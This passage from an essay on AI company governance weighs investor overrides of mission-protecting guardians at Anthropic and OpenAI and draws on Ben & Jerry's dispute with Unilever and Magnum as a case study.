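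Much depends on whether investors would recognize a real danger. Guardians will usually have to act before any harm occurs, on evidence that well-informed people interpret differently, whereas delaying a product reduces revenue almost at once. Shareholders who sincerely thought the trustees were exaggerating would believe they were removing unreasonable guardians, not putting humanity at risk, and that is exactly when Fried and Reiter expect them to vote. The public might not stop them either, since it would be hearing the same disputed evidence.

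Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a threat which keeps guardians from doing too much also makes them more likely to do too little. They say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good or bad for society, and that they want to point out a neglected drawback.

The record is little help in judging whether an override prevents crises. Anthropic has had no public crisis between investors and guardians, but Fried and Reiter list several possible reasons besides the override. The company is young and may have been lucky in its people. The trust has fewer powers than OpenAI's foundation, its purpose includes shareholders' returns, and the trustees do not sit on the board. Fried and Reiter say they cannot tell which of these explains the lack of a crisis, though they remain confident that the override makes one much less likely. Their confidence has to rest on their reasoning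 about incentives, because three companies are too few to support it. An override that nobody has used may have deterred reckless guardians or good ones, or the guardians may never have wanted to do anything that shareholders would mind.

The case for dismissal is also limited, since an investor override can restrain guardians who do too much but not guardians who do too little because they have fallen under investors' influence. Shareholders have no reason to dismiss trustees who always agree with them. Correcting that kind of capture would require giving the override to someone who wants the mission to succeed and gains nothing from the company's profits. At OpenAI, for example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can apparently intervene if the foundation keeps company directors who act against the mission. Fried and Reiter suspect that officials may lack the will, the means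 or the political influence to use this power well.

### Narrower remedies for bad trustees

Even people who accept this account of guardians can object that an override is too blunt. Removing trustees who take bribes, stop attending meetings or ignore the trust's purpose does not require letting shareholders end the whole safeguard. A court can remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust and leave the others in place. Anthropic's trust also has narrower checks, since the company and long-standing shareholders have enforcement rights and trustees serve one-year terms.

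These remedies are clearly better than a shareholder vote for dealing with misconduct. They require evidence of wrongdoing, and costing the shareholders money does not count, so honest trustees who delay a profitable model would have little to fear from them.

Fried and Reiter worry most about guardians who may be honest and hard-working but mistaken. Legal duties and one-year terms are much less useful against them. A trust's purpose can be so broad that almost any sincere decision fits within it, and a judge would probably hesitate to call a poor decision a breach. One-year terms don't help if most of the trustees share the error, because the trustees decide on one another's reappointment. A single eccentric might lose a seat, but a majority with the same blind spot would keep reappointing its members. A limit on the number of terms, which Anthropic's trust does not have, would at least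 bring in new people, although the existing trustees would still choose them.

The remaining reason for an override is to correct honest misjudgments. These are also the cases where an override is hardest to trust, because shareholders will tend to see a costly decision as a misjudgment whether or not it was one.

### Why investors might want a way out

An investor who buys new shares pays before knowing what the guardians will do. The company spends the money on chips, buildings and salaries, and the investor cannot reclaim it. Economists who study incomplete contracts call this exposure the hold-up problem. People invest less, or demand better terms, if someone else's later decisions could waste their investment.

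Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied this reasoning to company finance in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In their model, an entrepreneur has little money and cares about more than profit, while the investor cares only about profit. The entrepreneur should keep control if the investor can still expect an adequate return. Otherwise, the two may do better to agree that control will pass to the investor only in some circumstances. Anthropic's original override resembles this compromise because the guardians normally exercise their powers, and control passes to shareholders only if nearly all of them are alarmed enough to vote together.

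Shareholders needed the "failsafe" that Morley and colleagues designed because they could not rely on the trustees' self-interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company, so they lose nothing if the shares become worthless.

Suppose investors believe there is a 5% chance that guardians will one day wipe out the company. If nothing else changes, a share is worth 5% less to them than it would be without guardians. The company must then sell more shares or raise less money. Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before expenses from its share sales in November 2026, so each percentage point off the price would have cost it about $1.2 billion. Guardians may also reduce profits even if they never wipe out the company. Fried told Gioino that having to win over the trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears"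 of a fast-moving business.

People who care only about the mission also have reasons to take this seriously. Expensive capital would slow work on advanced models, which Anthropic believes safety research depends on. A demanding safeguard might also discourage other founders from adopting any safeguard. Gioino reports that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted guardians at the AI companies they started after leaving OpenAI. In the summary of their work, Fried and Reiter predict that any company that installs guardians in future will include an override like Anthropic's.

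An override that lets investors end a safeguard may leave the public better protected if the realistic alternative is no safeguard. The number of companies with safeguards also matters, because rivals without guardians can take up any profitable project that a guarded company abandons. Ten companies with moderate safeguards might therefore do more good than one with a strict safeguard. This argument assumes that investors insist on a way out, and the sums they have invested are some evidence of whether they do.

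### What OpenAI's investors accepted

OpenAI raised a great deal of money from investors who could not dismiss its guardians. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and eventually committed up to $13 billion, for 49% of the operating company. Other terms were also unattractive by ordinary standards. OpenAI capped investors' profits, and Fried and Reiter reproduce a notice telling every investor that it would be wise to see the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The notice also said that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

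Investors eventually pushed for better terms. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped company with an uncapped one. As Fried and Reiter report it, the condition concerned how much investors could earn, not whether they could remove the guardians. In December 2024, OpenAI also proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but after talks with the two attorneys general it dropped that part of the plan and removed the cap while keeping the guardians in place.

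The 2025 restructuring lets holders of two thirds of the votes outside the foundation remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter think this power has little force, because the foundation can immediately choose the replacements. It may be even weaker than they suggest. When the structure took effect, Microsoft owned 27% of the company and other investors and employees owned 47%. If votes follow ownership, Microsoft alone holds more than a third of the votes outside the foundation and can block any removal.

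OpenAI is thus good evidence that large investors will invest in a company without an override. It is weaker evidence that they understood the risk. Microsoft first invested years before the guardians dismissed Altman, and people who had never seen guardians act against a chief executive may have thought this unlikely. In June 2026 Fried told Gioino that the structure might still hurt OpenAI when it tried to sell shares to the public. In that case, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

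### What Anthropic's public offering shows

Before Anthropic's offering, some observers expected its governance to deter investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance 8.0 but thought the score might end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range for anything it assessed. One unknown was whether the trust would keep its status.

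The trust kept its status. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) described "a novel capital and corporate governance structure", including the trust's board majority and the founders' control of the general vote. Shareholders reportedly still had the power to end the trust, but outside investors could hardly use it without the founders.

Investors bought the shares anyway, and at a high price. Anthropic had aimed for between $70 and $78 a share (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*) but sold them at $83. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. Anthropic announced that the public offering had raised $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven technology companies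 bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading.

This makes it very hard to argue that investors will provide capital only if they can remove the guardians. It is much weaker evidence about whether the guardians lowered the share price, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the trust. They sold above the target range, but the company had disclosed its structure before the sale, so the range could already have allowed for it. Demand for AI shares may also have been strong enough to hide a discount of several percent.

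Buyers may also have counted on the founders, who together with the employees can overrule the trust in some circumstances. Each founder's shares were worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so investors could reasonably expect the founders to resist trustees who threatened to ruin the business. If they did, the offering tested investors' confidence in an override held by other people, and it doesn't show how they would price a company whose trustees nobody could restrain.

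Or perhaps investors did not expect the trust to do anything expensive. Mowshowitz thought that the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If so, a high share price doesn't indicate what investors would pay if the trustees were strict.

The $26.0 billion private sale is weaker evidence still. Five of the seven buyers already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so they had business reasons to invest. Zinner found that $12.5 billion of the money, from Google and AMD, counted toward financing the two companies had already promised. All seven buyers took shares without a general vote, which suggests that they did not require voting power over the trustees in order to invest.

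A discount would matter more to a young company than to an established one. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, and could have accepted a somewhat lower price without endangering its research. A new company with no revenue and a few hesitant backers is in a much weaker position, and might be able to raise money while keeping a safeguard only if the safeguard includes an override. Anthropic's original schedule fits this reasoning better than it fits the worry about outdated terms, because it made the override easiest to use while the company was young.

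## The case against an override

An override that reassures investors gives other people reason to worry, because it lets anyone who wants to weaken a safeguard appeal to the override's holders instead of having to persuade the safeguard's guardians. Holders who own shares may need little persuading. Critics therefore think any override invites capture, and some think it can do most of its harm even if no one uses it.

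### Promises that are easy to break

In economics, commitment means giving up some future choices so that others will believe a promise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why this can be necessary in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. Even if the government is sincere, people can see that once enough houses are standing, it will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood. So they build there anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

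A mission safeguard can fail in the same way. A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model gives up nothing until it has one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that on the day of the listing Dario Amodei described "an obsession with safety and public benefit" as part of Anthropic's DNA. Amodei may well mean it, but his sincerity is little help if shareholders can end a safeguard, because they will decide whether to keep it when they know what it costs them.

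An override matters even if the company never breaks its promise, because other people have to decide how far to rely on that promise. Legislators may regulate a company less strictly if they trust its safeguard. A rival may take longer over its own safety tests if it believes the company will finish testing before releasing anything. An override gives both of them less reason to rely on that promise.

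Anthropic's lawyers accepted part of this reasoning. Morley and colleagues explain that the supermajority needed to change the trust rises partly because of "the increasing need for commitment" as the company's technology becomes more powerful. But an override is also a commitment to investors that the guardians can't ruin them. A company can't fully assure both the public and its investors, because each would need final authority.

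Commitment theory does not require unchangeable safeguards. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. The theory is also a stronger objection to an override held by shareholders, who bear the cost of the company's promise, than to one held by a court or regulator that gains nothing from releasing the company from it.

### An override that nobody has to use

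Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that shareholders might control Anthropic's trustees without voting. Trustees who expect shareholders to take away their powers after an unwelcome decision may avoid making that decision. He thought Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked.

An override could lead even conscientious trustees to keep saving their authority for an emergency and never use it. Suppose the trustees think a new model needs three more months of testing but expect the shareholders to fight a delay. If the trustees lose, they will have no power over next year's model, which may be more dangerous, so giving way now seems prudent. Next year the model is worth more, the shareholders are more determined, and the same reasoning applies again.

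Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether trustees are afraid to act or see no need to, because in either case there would be no votes, dismissals or public disputes on record.

After reading Anthropic's charter, Stein-Perlman tentatively judged its voting thresholds reasonable. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the earlier concerns "all still stand in some form" and treats the absence of anything alarming as only slightly good news. Stein-Perlman did not want the trust to be all-powerful, and accepted that other people might need to intervene if it collapsed or did something illegitimate. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the trust agreement was secret.

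Fried and Reiter's case for an override depends on the threat of dismissal leading guardians to give up unreasonable decisions. Stein-Perlman worries that the same threat will also lead them to give up sound decisions that are expensive. The threat can't easily deter only the unreasonable ones, because a wise delay and a foolish one of the same length cost shareholders about the same.

Since Anthropic's listing, the trustees may have more to fear from the founders than from outside investors. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards.

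### Amoral drift

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They meant the tendency of public companies to lose their social commitments over time, even when many shareholders hold the same commitments.

Suppose a company avoids a profitable but polluting process, and a bidder who plans to use that process offers shareholders a high price. Some shareholders would rather keep the company clean. But each owns so few shares that their decision will hardly affect the result, so they feel little responsibility for the pollution and sell. The directors can foresee this, and may adopt the polluting process themselves before any bidder appears, to keep their jobs.

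Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay about a similar problem at Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had distrusted Elon Musk as an owner, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, so a hostile bid is not Anthropic's most likely problem.

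*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against ordinary shareholders when the greater danger came from employees and suppliers who own shares. These "superstakeholders" want the shares to rise, and they can also halt the company's work. An ordinary investor can sell its shares, but a company may not survive losing its researchers or computers. The note cites an interview in which Altman said OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

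Young companies usually pay people in shares because they lack the cash to pay them fully in wages. Somebody who lives on a salary has reason to prefer a stable company, since they could lose their job if a gamble fails and might gain nothing if it succeeds. Shares give employees more reason to favor the gamble, because they would gain if it succeeded. Skilled AI researchers also have less to lose, because they can easily find other work.

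Employees can have a great deal of money at stake. In roughly the year before an employee share sale in February 2024, OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion. Ignoring any dilution from new shares, an engineer's $1 million holding would have grown to about $2.8 million. Employees had few chances to sell, so a decision that upset the next buyer could cost them money they had been expecting for years.

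The guardians may be less attached to the company than the people pressing them are. The note discusses research on foundation-owned businesses, which seem to do well when the foundation's directors keep some distance from management but still think of themselves as "virtual owners". Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which may make it harder for managers to win them over but could also stop them from developing an owner's sense of responsibility.

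Drift can happen without an override, because employees can threaten to leave under any charter. But an override can also give them a legal power. At Anthropic, employees vote on the trust's designated director, which gives some of the company's superstakeholders a formal way to oppose its guardians.

They might not use it that way. Some people join Anthropic because they care about safety, and might side with trustees who wanted to delay a model. The note is also openly speculative about how far employees' shares explain what happened at OpenAI. Its argument about incentives is plausible but doesn't show that money usually outweighs employees' beliefs.

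### The need for capital

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). His main concern was the amount of money that AI needs, which led him to predict, in a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive."

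AI companies raise money in stages rather than all at once, so disappointing investors can jeopardize later funding. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss for the point that investors can use each new stage to press for less attention to safety. A guardian who blocks a model therefore has to consider the next funding round as well as the profit from that model. If the same investors hold an override, they can offer money on condition that shareholders vote to change the safeguard.

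Anthropic is in a stronger position than this suggests. According to Mowshowitz, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, in addition to the money from its share sales. The pressure comes more from its spending commitments. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that it will ask investors for patience during its first years on the stock market as it burns billions of dollars.

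Tallarita thought that good corporate governance could help for a time, but that governments should quickly accept their "inevitable role in AI safety", as they have with nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. The problem was still open in November 2026. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) talked with Tallarita about Anthropic's filing and what would make safety commitments last when they conflict sharply with profit.

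### An illustration: a blocked release

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's guardians block the release of a new model for six months so that researchers can finish testing it. Let C be the block's cost to the people who hold the override, and K their cost of organizing an override. Suppose K is $2 billion, including lawyers' fees, managers' time, the loss of staff who agree with the guardians, and the risk of angering the public or the government. If the holders consider only their own gains and losses, the block survives only if C is below K.

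If no rival is close, most customers will wait, and the delay will cost the holders $0.6 billion. If a rival launches a similar model during those six months, many customers will leave permanently and the holders will lose another $8 billion. C is therefore $0.6 billion plus the chance of a rival launch multiplied by $8 billion.

| Chance that a rival launches within six months | C | K | Result |
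|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.6 billion | $2 billion | The block survives |
| 10% | $1.4 billion | $2 billion | The block survives |
| 25% | $2.6 billion | $2 billion | The holders override it |
| 75% | $6.6 billion | $2 billion | The holders override it |

The block fails once the chance of a rival launch passes 17.5%. Only the rival's progress changes between rows, and the model is equally dangerous in all of them. Yet the guardians lose their power to delay the model just when race pressure gives everyone else at the company a reason to hurry the tests. More capable models will often be worth more to shareholders and able to do more harm, so C will tend to be high for the models that most need a careful check.

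The comparison leaves out the harm that the block prevents. A delay that prevents a catastrophe costs the holders as much as one that prevents nothing, unless they expect to suffer from the catastrophe or feel responsible for it. Fried and Reiter assume something like this when they predict that few shareholders would oppose guardians in a real emergency. Hart and Zingales give a reason to doubt this: people feel little responsibility for a result that their own vote is unlikely to change.

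The guardians may be less secure than the table suggests. An override that removes them also saves the holders the cost of later blocks. At a 10% chance of a rival launch, C is only $1.4 billion, but if the holders expect one more block of the same size, dismissing the guardians saves them $2.8 billion, which makes the override worthwhile. The guardians also don't know the exact value of K. If they think it might be as low as $1 billion, they may, as Stein-Perlman feared, hold back from a block that costs the holders $1.4 billion, even though it would have survived.

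C can rise even without a rival, because a company that has just disappointed the stock market has more to lose from another delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

Who holds the override affects both quantities. Thousands of scattered shareholders would struggle to organize, but Anthropic's seven founders know one another well. Together, their shares were worth roughly $140 billion at the offering price, so a delay that lowered the price by 5% would cost them about $7 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce their personal loss to about $1.4 billion, although they may also care about what their charities could have done with the other $5.6 billion.

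### Comparing the two errors

An override can do good when guardians fail and do harm when they are right. It helps overall if

**chance guardians fail × harm avoided > chance holders override sound guardians × harm caused.**

A failure by the guardians counts in favor of an override only if the override would correct it, so the risk that guardians will be too obedient to investors is not a reason to give investors an override.

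Suppose there is a 10% chance that the guardians fail in a way shareholders could correct with an override, and that correcting the failure avoids $50 billion of harm. The override's expected benefit is $5 billion. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that shareholders override sound guardians, and that this causes $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost is $20 billion, so the company would do better without the override, even though the guardians are five times as likely to fail as the shareholders are to override them wrongly. If a wrongful override would cause only $100 billion of harm, the expected cost falls to $2 billion and the company would do better with the override.

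One can therefore compare ratios without knowing every number. If a wrongful override does twenty times as much harm as a rightful one prevents, correctable failures must be more than twenty times as likely as wrongful overrides for the override to do more good than harm.

Nobody has a reliable figure for any of the four terms. Anthropic's shareholders have not dismissed its trustees, but that does not make the chance of a wrongful override zero. A count of actual votes would also miss the sound decisions that guardians abandoned for fear of an override. The harm avoided is partly measurable when it consists of investors' losses, since shares have a price, but damage that guardians do to the mission is much harder to measure.

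The harm from a wrongful override is the most uncertain factor because it depends on how dangerous AI models will be, and much of the disagreement about escape valves is about that danger. People who think a bad release could kill millions will reject almost any override held by investors, while people who expect AI to cause ordinary accidents that companies and courts can deal with may reasonably accept one.

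The terms in the comparison also affect one another, because the threat of dismissal changes how guardians behave. An estimate of how often guardians fail without an override therefore can't be applied unchanged to a company that has one.

### Whether one cautious company makes a difference

Fried and Reiter concede that an override would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society". They also think guardians at only one or two companies would do little good, because rivals without guardians "will rush to seize profitable opportunities" that the guarded companies give up. If they are right, a wrongful override does less harm than it seems to. For example, when a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, overriding the guardians might expose the public to that danger only a month earlier.

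Anthropic seems to hold a similar view about acting alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic indicates in its filing that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that other measures to slow the most advanced AI work must cover the whole industry. It also suggests that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. A trustee who tried to delay that work would face a very large C.

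This is a serious reply to the illustration, because the approaching launch that raises C may also reduce the good a block can do. But it applies only when the rival's model carries the same danger. If one company's model has a hidden flaw, or is so poorly secured that criminals could steal it, a rival's release does not make that company's release any safer. A second dangerous model may also reach people whom the first did not. Even a short delay can give software companies time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit, and a public block might alert a government that also has authority over the rival.

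The reply also leads to conclusions that its supporters may not want. If guardians at one company do almost no good, that is a stronger reason for the company to have no guardians, or for governments to require them everywhere, than for the company to appoint guardians and then let investors dismiss them.

### Raising the cost of an override

A company can raise K, for instance by requiring more votes. In the illustration, raising K from $2 billion to $5 billion would keep the block in place until the chance of a rival launch reached 55%. Anthropic takes this approach with its rising supermajority.

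Keeping K ahead of C is difficult in a fast-growing company. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November 2026, so a delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would have cost its shareholders $9.65 billion in May and $15 billion six months later. A fixed voting threshold does not rise with the company's value. Having many small shareholders makes votes harder to collect, but Hart and Zingales suggest it may also make each voter feel less responsible for the result.

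A higher K protects foolish guardians as well as wise ones. If eccentric trustees delayed a harmless model at a cost of $4 billion, shareholders facing a K of $5 billion would have to accept the delay. Raising K therefore makes both wrongful overrides and corrections of real failures less likely. That is worthwhile if wrongful overrides do far more harm than uncorrected failures, but it does not help anyone tell a wrongful override from a justified one.

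### Pressure outside the law

A safeguard with no legal override may still be overridden informally, as OpenAI's was in 2023. In the illustration, suppose that employees could force the guardians to give in by threatening to resign, that this would cost the employees $3 billion, and that any block would cost them as much as it cost the shareholders. Raising K for the legal override from $2 billion to $5 billion would then protect only blocks that cost each group up to $3 billion, because above that amount the employees would threaten to resign.

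Allowing an override vote does not stop anyone from resigning or withholding money. It gives the guardians' opponents an additional route, and they can choose whichever is easier. Supporters can fairly say that a vote is better than a mass resignation, because it has a threshold and a known electorate and need not threaten the company's survival. But a vote would reduce informal pressure only if people felt bound to try it first and to accept the result. That might happen, but nobody has evidence from an AI company that it does.

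Another approach is to make informal pressure less attractive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that had drifted from the mission could adjust the measurements, so the note suggests having an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge safety performance. Such share awards also usually depend on three years of results, but some dangers may take much longer to appear, and few researchers would accept a job if they had to wait decades for their pay.

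The company could also borrow money and pay employees and suppliers in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if its founders abandon the mission. Either would make existing shareholders poorer if the company gave up its mission, which would make both legal and informal overrides more expensive. The note's main objection was that private companies could not sell such bonds to the general public and would find too few wealthy buyers. Anthropic is now a listed company with easier access to public investors, but to cover even a small part of its spending, it would need a great many of them to accept a low return.

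## What happened where investors could not dismiss the guardians

Investors had no agreed power to dismiss the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, the two companies that Fried and Reiter contrast with Anthropic. Each company had a public crisis in which the guardians lost.

### The 2000 agreement at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board.

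Unilever kept control of money and operations. It appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors. Nobody could remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it. The board was responsible for the company's social mission, its charitable giving and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that most directors reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand.

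The guardians could therefore decide what the brand should stand for, but they had no staff to carry this out. The agreement also allowed the mission to evolve only in keeping with its history, and the company's articles described it as "progressive, nonpartisan". With wording this general, people could easily disagree about whether a new cause fit the mission.

For about twenty years, the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says that it objected because the closure would go against the social mission, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is accurate, guardians whom the owner could not dismiss made it accept a commercial cost without a public crisis. The independent directors did sometimes consider suing, though.

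### The Israeli license

From about 2014, activists pressed the board to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders, such as the West Bank. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, went on selling there. He apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location.

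On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had insisted on that sentence against the wishes of the board, which had made the decision not to renew but didn't control the company's website. The board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

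Fried and Reiter think the directors went beyond their mandate. The historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict is hard to describe as nonpartisan. But the directors also had explicit power over trademark licenses, and this decision was about a license. Fried and Reiter give the most detailed account available, and they disclose that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

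Unilever bore most of the reaction. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel. Fried and Reiter, and Gioino, name seven between them that decided to sell their Unilever holdings: Arizona, Colorado, Florida, Illinois, New Jersey, New York and Texas. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion. Some consumers boycotted Unilever's products in return, Zinger sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

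In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee who had been about to lose his license. The settlement made him the owner of the business in Israel and the West Bank, with permanent rights to run it under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued, and Unilever settled with them in December, before any court had decided whether the company was entitled to make the transfer.

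The directors did win some concessions in the settlement. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by Mittal, unless it had a reasonable objection. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. But Unilever rejected Mittal's choices, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken its promises and blocked the company from speaking about Israel. Unilever denied the claims.

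### How much of Unilever's loss the dispute explains

Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement, according to Gioino. The shares dropped 8% in the first week and were down more than a fifth after six months. Fried and Reiter put the loss at almost $10 billion over a very short period.

Both figures include losses with other causes. On July 19, 2021, the day of the announcement, fears about a new Covid variant pushed down share prices around the world. Three days later, Unilever's shares fell again after it published disappointing results. Fried and Reiter mention the results, and their figure may largely reflect them. It matches a fall of about 6% in a company worth $150 billion, and the headline of the article they cite for the 6% attributes the fall to rising commodity prices.

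A longer period includes more unrelated news. By the end of Gioino's six months, investors had also learned that Unilever had tried to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK, and its shares had fallen sharply in response.

An event study could separate some of these causes by comparing Unilever's share price changes with those of similar companies on the days news of the dispute broke, to remove the effect of the wider market. Neither Gioino nor Fried and Reiter attempt one.

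The amounts are another reason to doubt that the ice cream dispute caused Unilever's $20 billion fall in value. The states held less than 1% of the company, and other investors bought what they sold. Fried and Reiter say the loss was far larger than the value of Ben & Jerry's. The dispute could therefore explain the whole fall only if investors expected it to reduce sales of other products, such as Dove soap and Hellmann's mayonnaise, or had lost confidence in Unilever's management. Some investors may have reacted in these ways, but the dispute probably accounts for a small part of the fall.

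The departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, also had several possible causes. Jope announced his retirement in September 2022, after the GSK bid had failed and Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into underperforming companies, had joined the board. Peltz had advised Jope to end the Ben & Jerry's boycott, so the dispute may have contributed.

But the guardians did cause Unilever considerable trouble. The company spent years in litigation, and it says that in March 2025 at least nine states still had Unilever or Ben & Jerry's on their lists of companies boycotting Israel.

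### How the new owner replaced the guardians

In December 2025, Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. It kept a stake of just under 20% (Inklebarger 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever spun off the brands partly to protect itself from the Ben & Jerry's directors.

Magnum then changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws, which Unilever had never tried. The new bylaws limited independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of business integrity, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Magnum had no agreed power to dismiss the guardians, but its new requirements for directors had emptied every independent seat by early 2026, leaving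 only the owner's two appointees.

Whether Magnum was entitled to do this is still in dispute. A federal judge dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit on August 21, 2026, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The judge ruled that the merger agreement did not entitle the independent directors to sue on the company's behalf. Inklebarger quotes the court as acknowledging that this was "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules.

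Fried and Reiter concede that if the rules are lawful, the directors may have been accountable to the owner all along, although everyone acted as if they were not for more than four years. In that case, Ben & Jerry's would be a poor example of guardians whom nobody could override. The ruling also exposes a weakness in the original design, because protection from dismissal is worth much less to guardians who cannot go to court on the company's behalf when its owner ignores their powers.

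Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had appointed the directors improperly and was undermining the independence of its social mission. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. Mirza (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*) reports that the new directors have worked on causes such as civil rights, economic equity and free speech. They may well believe in the mission, but the process that gave them their seats began when the owner forced out their predecessors.

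Magnum has since defended the change by attacking Mittal's conduct. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports Magnum's allegation that she was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and says they set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. The allegation, if true, gave Magnum a reason to remove one director, but it would not explain rules that led all of them to leave.

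The owners also controlled funding. In June 2025 Unilever stopped its donations to the foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and said the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit. A year later, the foundation warned that it might have to stop operating. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to providing funds, as Harvey (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*. The dispute shows how vulnerable guardians are when they depend on the owner's money, though it isn't clear proof of retaliation, because an audit is a normal condition for a donation.

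Cohen accuses Magnum of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing President Trump, while Magnum maintains that Ben & Jerry's is still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*). Cohen was still campaigning against the owner in December 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026). The fight has not visibly hurt Magnum so far. Its quarterly revenue rose by more than 12%, but that figure covers all of its brands, and *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026) credits the weather.

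### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's guardians had far more legal power than those at Ben & Jerry's. The directors of its nonprofit fully controlled the operating company, despite Microsoft's large stake.

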